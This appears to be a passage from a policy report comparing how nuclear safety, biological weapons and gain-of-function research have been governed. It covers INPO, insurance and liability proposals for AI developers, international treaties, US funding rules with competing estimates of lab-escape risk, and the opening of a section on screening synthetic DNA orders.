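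INPO does no lobbying, which helps it be strict. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, lobbies for the oil industry and writes many of its safety standards. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could easily meet. The institute set up a safety centre after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, but the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* called for an independent safety body with no advocacy role, and suggested separating the centre from the institute.

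Sanctions also help explain the difference between INPO and Responsible Care. Chemical executives put pressure on one another too, but a firm that ignored them kept its insurance and its permission to operate, while a utility risked losing both. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can only supplement government oversight. Peach Bottom supports this conclusion, because neither INPO's warnings nor its lowest grade shut the plant down.

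### Nuclear models for AI

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island might damage all their reputations. Partly for this reason, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, argues for compulsory insurance in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Under the proposal, the major developers would have to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they owned together. The law would leave ordinary risks to ordinary insurers, and would stop a developer from merely insuring itself through a subsidiary.

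As Shavell showed, compulsory insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful its customers are. Insurers that compete for customers may charge too little or accept superficial precautions. A single mutual insurer would have less reason to, since its members would pay for one another's accidents. Friedman's plan for shared liability relies on the same incentive, but a mutual would also have a permanent staff to find out what each developer was doing.

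Applying this model to AI is difficult for two reasons. First, NEIL insures utilities against losing their own reactors, which they already want to avoid. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people, so developers have less reason to buy cover, and Trout accepts that such an insurer is unlikely to form without legal intervention. Second, NEIL can set premiums using INPO's grades, which draw on decades of minor failures at similar plants. An AI insurer would first have to work out which minor failures predict a disaster.

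*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with better records of how developers manage risk. Like Marchant, it notes that courts can hold a firm to voluntary standards, and it adds that following common practice is not always a defence. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, even though most tugs lacked one. The paper suggests that a federal body could certify developers who document their safety work properly. A limit on liability, like the one reactor operators have under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, could encourage developers to take part.

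But a limit on liability attracts a developer only if it is below what the developer could pay anyway. The firm in the earlier example has a 0.1 chance of causing a disaster and can lose at most 50, so a limit of 50 would not help it. A limit of 30 would reduce its expected payment from 5 to 3. The firm would then accept certification that cost up to 2, but it would also have less to lose from an accident. Offering limited liability in exchange for certification improves safety only if certification prevents more harm than the lower liability causes.

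Inspection by rivals would be harder to copy in AI. American utilities have traditionally served separate areas, so a visitor from another company learned little that could hurt the host. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their training methods are valuable secrets. Competition is already causing this problem in nuclear power, where INPO is drawing up non-disclosure agreements so that it can talk to some designers of new reactors. An AI inspectorate could rely solely on permanent staff, but it would then lack the up-to-date knowledge that visiting engineers bring to INPO.

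Even so, inspectors who could enter a laboratory would see things that outside testers miss. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before releasing them. The greater obstacle is that no American statute requires an AI developer to hold an operating licence like a reactor's. If a laboratory ignored a bad grade, its inspectors would face roughly the situation INPO faced at Peach Bottom in 1986, but with no regulator able to withdraw permission to operate.

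### The complaint that nuclear rules cost too much

INPO is cheap to run. Its budget is about $110 million a year, or little more than $1 million for each American reactor, although utilities also lend it staff. Critics of nuclear regulation object instead to the binding rules and slow licensing that back INPO.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. In the one on the NRC, he complains that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and accuses the agency of guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the cost. He instructs it to revise its rules thoroughly, decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable.

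The complaint has some merit, because a country that does not build reactors may burn more coal and gas, which also does partly irreversible harm. But the small number of new reactors is weak evidence of how much the rules burden the industry. The oil spill commission says the industry long failed to expand because of the reaction to Three Mile Island. If that is right, rules that prevent another such accident also protect the industry's chance to grow.

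The case for looser dose limits is weaker still for existing plants. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, said these plants have no trouble meeting the current limits. He also expected designers to stay fairly close to other countries' standards, since they want to sell their reactors abroad.

In July 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory proposed higher dose limits, and the review of the principle was still under way in January 2026. Some developers had meanwhile chosen a pilot programme in which the Energy Department, rather than the NRC, authorises new reactors. INPO had not yet decided on its role in that programme, but Place said its relations with the NRC had not changed.

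The pilot programme could weaken INPO's influence over new companies. Companies that use the NRC's two established licensing routes must meet its rule on staff training, and utilities do so through an accreditation system that INPO runs. A developer that goes through the Energy Department may need INPO less. TerraPower has become the first developer of advanced reactors to join INPO, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. But Place said that INPO had hardly spoken to some of the other new companies, many of which are designing very small reactors. He also warned that a serious accident at any plant, including a new company's, would cause trouble for the whole industry.

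## Binding treaties with weak enforcement on nuclear safety and biological weapons

INPO's standards are voluntary, but utilities have strong reasons to follow them. A treaty, by contrast, can legally bind a government even when nobody can check what it does or penalise it. Wilson expects states to respect a binding treaty on dangerous technologies more than a voluntary one. The treaties on nuclear safety and biological weapons test that expectation well, because they require a great deal of governments but give outsiders little power to check or enforce compliance.

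### Reporting accidents before and after Chernobyl

Binding international rules covered safety in the air and at sea long before they covered reactors. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) attributes the difference to the fact that a power plant, unlike a ship or an aeroplane, never leaves its country. In the 1960s the IAEA tried to draft a general agreement on emergency help but gave up. After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention. IAEA members chose to start with advisory rules because a treaty would take time and could build on those rules later.

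Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, drafted the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). They recommended that countries report any accident that might send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, keep officials on call day and night, and test their communication lines often. But the guidelines only advised neighbouring countries on what to include in any arrangements they chose to make.

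On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government disclosed the accident nearly three days later, after a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. The head of the Soviet delegation later blamed the delay on a failure to understand the accident's scale. When a reporter asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, whether a treaty would have made any difference, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

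Blix's answer is only partly convincing, because the guidelines were narrow as well as voluntary. A government that had no existing arrangement with Sweden could have followed them exactly and still not warned the Swedes.

Governments negotiated the treaty quickly. The IAEA's board asked for a draft on 21 May, and experts from 62 countries met from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, along with a separate convention on emergency assistance. Fifty countries signed immediately.

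Chernobyl had changed what governments wanted. Western European countries put their losses, mainly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars, so they now had a stake in the safety of foreign reactors. Countries with reactors also feared for the industry. Indonesia's delegate said the accident had dealt nuclear energy a "near-fatal blow", according to the IAEA's record of the meeting, and several governments hoped the treaties would restore public confidence. The drafters could also build on the 1985 guidelines, which Boyle (1999), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship of Treaties and Soft Law*, identifies as the basis for the rapid agreement.

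The treaty also imposed few obligations. A government must report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and the release could matter for another country's safety. It can insist that others keep some of the information confidential. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although the five nuclear powers of the time promised to report them voluntarily. The Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, but the conference put off that proposal. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, considers the two conventions a considerable achievement but thinks they reflect the states' determination to keep control of nuclear matters.

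The evidence since then is mixed. In October 1986 the Soviet Union promptly told the IAEA about an accident on one of its nuclear submarines in the Atlantic. According to United Nations records, Blix told the General Assembly that the Soviet Union had acted "in the spirit of the Convention". The convention had not yet taken effect when the submarine sank, so the Soviet Union probably reported the accident because of political expectations rather than a legal duty.

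In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country reported a release. The amounts were too small to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, even if the material was its own. The convention has 136 parties, by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's count, but it gives none of them the right to inspect a suspected source.

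### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

A treaty on preventing accidents took much longer. Klaus Töpfer, the German environment minister, proposed one in 1991, and about 100 experts then drafted it over two years and seven meetings. Countries with few or no reactors wanted detailed rules for all civil nuclear facilities, and some wanted the IAEA to impose compulsory controls. Countries with large nuclear industries wanted a short list of principles for power plants only. They got most of what they wanted, but promised a separate treaty on radioactive waste, which followed in 1997.

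Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, each member must license its reactors, inspect them and be able to withdraw a licence. It must also keep its regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. But many of these duties only require members to take "appropriate steps". The preamble, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*, commits members to general principles rather than detailed standards.

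Every three years each country reports on its own performance, and the others question its report behind closed doors. There are no penalties, and members who disagree about what the treaty requires can only consult one another. The drafters called the treaty an "incentive" convention. They expected self-interest and the opinion of other nuclear countries to work better than outside control.

This mild approach attracted members. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined, and by April 2026, 95 states had ratified the convention, according to NTI. Members surveyed for *Nuclear Safety*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), said that the reports and the duty to have a strong, independent regulator were among the convention's most useful features. Some people were concerned that the public could see so little of the proceedings. The survey is weak evidence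 of safer reactors because it mainly records the opinions of participating governments.

Japan's experience is less encouraging. Its nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of a pro-nuclear ministry, which was hard to reconcile with the convention's duty to keep regulation and promotion separate. Yet according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, members concluded at the end of the April 2005 review meeting that every country present was complying with the convention. NISA's conflict of interest was known at the time, so the reviewers either overlooked it or chose to tolerate it.

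Governments write their own reports under the convention and receive no grade, so in practice this binding treaty puts less pressure on a badly run plant than INPO's voluntary standards do.

### The Swiss proposal and the Vienna Declaration

In December 2013, nearly three years after the Fukushima meltdowns, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the convention. It would have required countries to design new plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that contaminate land for a long time. Countries would also have had to apply these aims when deciding what to improve at existing plants. This second requirement was the expensive one, because many old reactors would have needed new equipment.

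Two-thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a conference on an amendment to toughen the nuclear safety convention, but Russia and the United States opposed the amendment, according to Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. One objection was that it could get stuck in national parliaments. Three-quarters of the convention's 77 parties, or at least 58, would have had to ratify it, and even then it would have bound only the parties that ratified it. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, warned against a "two speed" system.

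On 9 February 2015 the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration, printed in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), is a political commitment to principles that guide members "as appropriate". For new plants, it is slightly more specific than the amendment because it adds the aim of avoiding early releases. For old plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Members also agreed to cover the principles in their future national reports.

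Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". But *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement from his own agency, ENSI, quotes him calling the result a success.

The amendment and the declaration each had advantages. The amendment would have joined a treaty with no penalties and might have taken many years to come into force, whereas the declaration applied to all 77 parties immediately. But the governments that refused the amendment accepted much of its content in the non-binding declaration. They evidently thought a legal duty would burden them even without penalties, perhaps because courts and opponents of nuclear power at home could have used it against them.

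The European Union had already put a similar aim into binding law for its members in July 2014. The European Commission can take a government that ignores this law to the EU's court, so the aim has more force there than it would have had in the convention.

### The biological weapons ban and the Soviet programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making, acquiring or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows germs and toxins for peaceful purposes, such as producing vaccines. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment, so an inspector would often have to judge what the owner intended.

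The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Soviet negotiators rejected inspections on their territory, and Western governments accepted this partly because they saw little military value in biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

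The Soviet Union broke the treaty almost from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, to expand its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Doctors had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and an epidemic could have permanently undone that. Nobody outside the Soviet leadership had the power to stop the work.

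In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials doubted this but could not visit the site. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to let British and American experts visit, but the visits ended within a few years, and the experts never got into the main military laboratories.

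### Verification since 1995

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol under which countries would declare relevant laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations at short notice. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed that December when Washington proposed to end the negotiators' mandate. American officials argued that inspectors would miss a well-hidden programme but might expose companies' trade secrets and research on defences against biological attack.

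Inspectors would probably have missed a good deal, but inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a government values a secret arsenal at 10 and expects to lose 40 if others discover it. It will cheat only if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. Inspections that raised that chance from 10 to 30 percent would deter it, even though they would still miss the arsenal 70 percent of the time. But this works only if the threatened loss is real, and the Soviet Union suffered few consequences from the suspicion it aroused after Sverdlovsk.

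Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in December 2022 to strengthen the treaty, including its verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it was still meeting in December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the group that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

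President Trump promised in September 2025 to lead an effort to verify the ban with the help of AI, a marked change from the American position of 2001. But the working group decides by consensus, so any government can block a proposal. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) wants new measures to cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as risks from AI. A broader package would protect against more threats but also give governments more to disagree about.

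### How much the binding form adds

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) also uses the scales of obligation, precision and delegation. On these scales, the instruments compare roughly as follows.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 guidelines on reporting accidents | Low | Moderate | Low |
| 1986 notification convention | High | Moderate | Low (states can opt out of arbitration) |
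| 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety | High | Low | Low |
| 2015 Vienna Declaration | Low | Moderate | Low |
| 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | High | Moderate | Low (any investigation is open to veto) |

Agreements on nuclear safety and biological weapons vary greatly in how strongly they bind governments, but all of them delegate little authority to outside bodies. When governments replaced guidelines with treaties, they accepted new duties without giving anyone else much power to enforce them.

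A sceptic can point to Sverdlovsk and Fukushima as evidence that a binding rule adds little if nobody checks compliance. The Soviet case is strong evidence that a treaty without such checks cannot stop a determined government. It is weaker evidence about whether the treaty restrained other countries, because nobody can count the weapons programmes that governments never started. The United States' decision to give up its biological weapons in 1969 complicates the matter further, because no treaty yet required it to.

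Defenders of the ban reply that it makes the weapons illegitimate and gives other countries grounds to complain. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and the Soviet Union had to go to some trouble to hide its programme. When Britain and the United States demanded access after Pasechnik's defection, Moscow could not answer that the work was legal.

But without inspections, false complaints are as hard to settle as true ones. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. Innocent countries also struggle to prove their innocence, and some Soviet officials apparently believed the United States had secretly continued its own programme.

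Boyle argues that precise soft standards can do more than a vague treaty. Governments will accept more detail when they are not legally bound. The IAEA's safety standards are far more detailed than the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and Boyle thinks a country that ignores them could be presumed to have neglected its general legal duty to control nuclear risks. On this view, the standards supply the detail for a duty that the treaty creates.

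Precision does not guarantee compliance either. By 1986 the IAEA had prepared five codes and 55 guides on the safety of nuclear power plants, yet the reactor at Chernobyl lacked the steel-and-concrete containment that was standard in France and West Germany. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but for most of the time since, fewer than half did so.

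Outside pressure helped close some of the most dangerous reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires a country to shut down a plant that it cannot make safe, but lets it take account of its energy needs when choosing the date. The European Union made closing old Soviet-designed reactors a condition of membership for Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, and helped pay for the closures. Lithuania shut its last Chernobyl-type reactor at the end of 2009. Russia has the same duty under the convention but faced no such condition, and it still runs several Chernobyl-type reactors, with safety modifications.

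## Funding conditions on research that makes viruses more dangerous

Governments can also restrain dangerous work by refusing to pay for it. The United States has relied mainly on this method for experiments expected to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, often called gain-of-function research. Scientists do such work to learn which changes in a natural virus should worry health officials and to prepare vaccines and drugs. But an altered virus could infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic, which nobody could undo. Like the NIH Guidelines of 1976, these funding rules do not bind laboratories that take no federal money.

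### The bird flu experiments of 2011

In the 2000s the H5N1 strain of bird flu killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams used NIH money, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

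The teams hoped to identify genetic changes that health officials could watch for in wild viruses. When they tried to publish, a board that advises the US government asked them to wait, because the details might help someone make a weapon. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, an international group of flu researchers then announced a 60-day pause in early 2012 that ended up lasting more than eight months. Both papers appeared that year.

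Like the biologists of 1974, these researchers paused their own experiments. But they had already made the viruses, and they resumed work without agreement on how large the risk was. In 2013, 22 virologists announced plans for similar research on another bird flu, H7N9. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) pointed out in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that no international rules existed for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

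### The funding pause and the reviews that followed

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments and asked for a numerical assessment of the risks. In *Vagueness and costs of the pause on gain-of-function (GOF) experiments on pathogens*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2014) objected that the pause had come before any meaningful discussion. They also saw little need for it because the government had presumably been giving such experiments extra review since 2012.

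The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, ended its funding pause in December 2017 by adopting a review framework, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). Agencies such as NIH had to refer a proposal to the department if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A panel then weighed the risks and benefits. Its recommendation did not bind the agency, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

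The panel reviewed only four projects, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the department's preparedness office (ASPR). The 2014 pause had covered two of them. The panel accepted both with changes, which became conditions of the grants, and NIH released the money in 2019.

Such a small number could mean that few scientists proposed dangerous work, or that agencies failed to refer it. The government's audit office, GAO, said in January 2023 that the test for referral "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", so the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*). In 2026 GAO found that the department's reviews generally covered the risks and the proposed safeguards, but that the department did not always share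 key information about the reviews with the public. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the reviews work.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy for every agency that funds biological research, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months. Meanwhile, agencies halted 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese-language report published by Huxiu (2026).

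The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and reviving an extinct one. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms. A single independent body must review any project that might produce one of the outcomes before an agency can fund it. Purely computational studies are mostly exempt.

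Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy. If they or their institutions break the rules, they can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. New grants must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue over a false statement. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous.

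These sanctions are much stronger than a nonbinding recommendation. The audits also address part of the problem at Hamaoka, where the regulator relied on what the company chose to show it. Agencies were due to publish detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and the 2025 suspension remains in force until they publish it and the new reviews are in place.

### Whom the rules bind

| Laboratory | Position under the 2026 policy |
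|---|---|
| American, with federal life-science funding | Cannot use federal money for banned work, and must report such work paid for by others |
| American, without federal funding | "Strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and may lose eligibility for future funding if it does not |
| Foreign, with American funding | Must meet American safety standards, and can receive nothing if it is in a country of concern |
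| Foreign, without American funding | Not covered |

The same document is therefore hard law for some laboratories and soft law for others. A privately funded laboratory must still obey the federal rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. But those rules deal mainly with security and safe handling, and usually let the owner decide whether an experiment is worth the risk. The 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require a statute. For now, it leaves privately funded work to a group of officials who will "explore" further measures.

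Other American biosafety rules also leave out research done without federal funding. NIH (2026) has proposed a replacement for its Guidelines, but compliance would still be a condition of funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticizes the rules on ordering synthetic DNA for the same gap.

Grant conditions have an advantage over a statute because they can apply to laboratories abroad. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam received NIH funding, and American officials inspected it every three years. Congress could not simply have ordered a Dutch hospital to accept inspections. But Fouchier also had money from the European Union. If the United States stops funding such a laboratory, the work may continue, and American officials will have less influence over it.

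### How likely is an escape?

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens*, called for a halt until there was a rigorous and credible risk assessment. They based their own estimate on American accident reports from 2004 to 2010, which recorded four infections among staff in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. They put the chance that an infected worker would set off a pandemic at 5 to 60 percent.

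Multiplying these figures gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent that a laboratory will cause a pandemic in any year. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research* gives the resulting estimate as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The 2,000 comes from multiplying the lowest death toll by the higher probability, and using the lower probability would give 200.

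In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier started from the same accident reports and reached a very different estimate. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the risk of infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He then lowered that figure to account for each of his laboratory's precautions and concluded that its ten workers would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed almost every step in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

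| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | He divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, and trained staff working in pairs | 10 | Some allowance is fair, but no data support this figure |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 | Accident rates already reflect vaccination against many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after an accident | 5 | Accident rates already reflect treatment too, and the drugs may not work on an altered virus |
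| Less virus given off by vaccinated and treated workers | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely, even if everything goes well |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support this figure, and somebody must notice the infection first |
| A virus adapted to ferrets rather than people | 2 | This is uncertain, and it weakens the reason for doing the experiments |

Together these steps divide the risk by nearly 3 million. The starting point is doubtful too. If nobody observes an event in a given number of years, statisticians usually treat any annual rate up to three divided by that number as compatible with the record. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is about 0.15 percent a year, not far below the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

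Fouchier also multiplies the precautions as if they would fail independently, the same error that weakened Japan's backup systems before the Fukushima accident. If nobody notices an infection, neither the drugs nor the quarantine will work. Suppose quarantine divides the risk by 100 when staff notice an infection, but they miss 1 infection in 20. On average, quarantine then divides the risk by only about 17. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they believed it was harmless. People who receive such material may be unvaccinated and have no reason to isolate themselves.

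Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also uncertain. They apply the accident record of laboratories working on many pathogens to a few laboratories with unusually strong precautions, and they assume that the altered virus would spread well among people. Fouchier has a declared interest in the outcome, but he was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to his own.

### What the estimates imply for a statute

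The table's mixed case combines inputs from both sides. It uses Fouchier's infection rate and his adjustment for special cabinets, but replaces his two factors of 100 with a single factor of 8 and drops the vaccine, drug and ferret adjustments. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, so the table also gives the chance of at least one pandemic if 14 laboratories continue this work for ten years.

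| Inputs | Chance per laboratory-year | Chance over ten years, 14 laboratories | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 to 13 percent | 200 to 1.4 million |
| Mixed case | 1 in 11 million to 1 in 930,000 | 0.001 to 0.015 percent | 0.2 to 1,500 |
| Fouchier | Below 1 in 33 billion | Below 1 in 200 million | Below 0.05 |

All three rows use Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, which Fouchier considers unrealistic. Even with those tolls, his probabilities make the expected harm so small that a law delaying one useful vaccine would probably cause more deaths than it prevented. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the research is justified only if its benefits are very large. The mixed case could support either conclusion, depending mostly on how many people a pandemic would kill.

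Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, estimated that accidents in all such American research together had a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic each year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four, assuming a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The resulting worldwide estimate of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's.

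On the same assumption, three-quarters of the danger lies outside the United States, where an American statute would have little effect. Within the United States, a statute would add most where federal money does not already give officials control. Both H5N1 teams depended on NIH money, so the funding rules could have stopped them. A high estimate of the risk is therefore a strong argument for controlling the experiments, but it supports a new statute only to the extent that private money pays for them or soon could.

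### The dispute over binding rules

Some scientists want a legal authority over every laboratory. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told a Senate subcommittee in 2022 that oversight should have the force of law, apply no matter who pays for the research, and belong to an agency that does not fund or perform research. The last requirement would address a weakness of the 2017 framework, in which NIH decided which of the proposals it wanted to fund needed further review. *A Plea for Caution* argued in 2012 that only a few laboratories with the highest level of security should do this work, a limit that a funder can impose only on its own grantees.

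*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applies a test from the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. The test requires that an experiment that endangers lives offer benefits that offset the risk, and that there be no safer way to obtain them.

Defenders of the research say it already has practical uses. The CDC sent teams to Cambodia because viruses there carried mutations that the ferret experiments had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that if, for example, only a quarter of ferret-adapted viruses were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but officials who relied on the experiments would pursue the wrong virus at least three times out of four. Fouchier can hardly argue both that we can learn a great deal about human pandemics from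 the viruses and that they would spread poorly among humans. He also compares the laboratory risk with that from nature, which has produced a flu pandemic about every 30 years, or a chance of roughly 3 percent a year. Laboratories add almost nothing to this on his figures, but 14 laboratories would add about 1.4 percentage points on Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure.

Many virologists fear that broad rules will stop useful work. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the 2026 policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an ASM official says the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Huxiu reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, sees the policy as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious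 disease. The same report quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy might turn out too loose or too strict.

The 40 projects halted in 2025 are these critics' best evidence. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so research on it is an odd target for a policy aimed at catastrophic accidents. Some of the halted work concerned antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. The new policy replaces the earlier lists of pathogens with a general test of risk. This change makes the policy harder to evade by choosing an unlisted virus, but scientists will also have more trouble knowing in advance what it forbids.

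Vague wording would do more damage in a statute than in grant conditions, because a statute would apply to everyone and Congress would be slow to correct it. Grant conditions are easier to change, but American scientists have had to follow a series of different rules since 2012. In 2025 the president could halt projects across the country without a vote in Congress, and a successor could restart them just as quickly. A company planning a laboratory might reasonably prefer a narrow law that stays the same.

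The main bill before Congress would give the system a firmer legal basis but would not cover privately funded research. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create an independent board of nine members, including five scientists from outside government, and federal agencies could not fund high-risk research without its approval. The bill lists many of the pathogens it covers, which makes it clearer than the 2026 policy, and lets the board add others. Herrin reports in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* that a Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, having backed a version in the previous Congress. In August 2026 it was still awaiting a full Senate vote, according to the bill tracker Modern Action, and its companion in the House had not left committee by June. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before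 this Congress ends in early January 2027.

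## Voluntary screening of synthetic DNA orders

Governments can control dangerous experiments through the companies that supply a laboratory's materials, as well as through rules on its grants. Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA by submitting a sequence online to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. They use it to develop vaccines and drugs, but someone could also use it to rebuild a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus.

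Screening is the check a supplier makes before it fills an order. Software compares the sequence with lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an expert usually reviews any match. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and, if the sequence is worrying, asks what it is for. It can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities. A refusal comes before any harm, which matters because nobody could undo the spread of a virus.

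### How suppliers wrote the first rules

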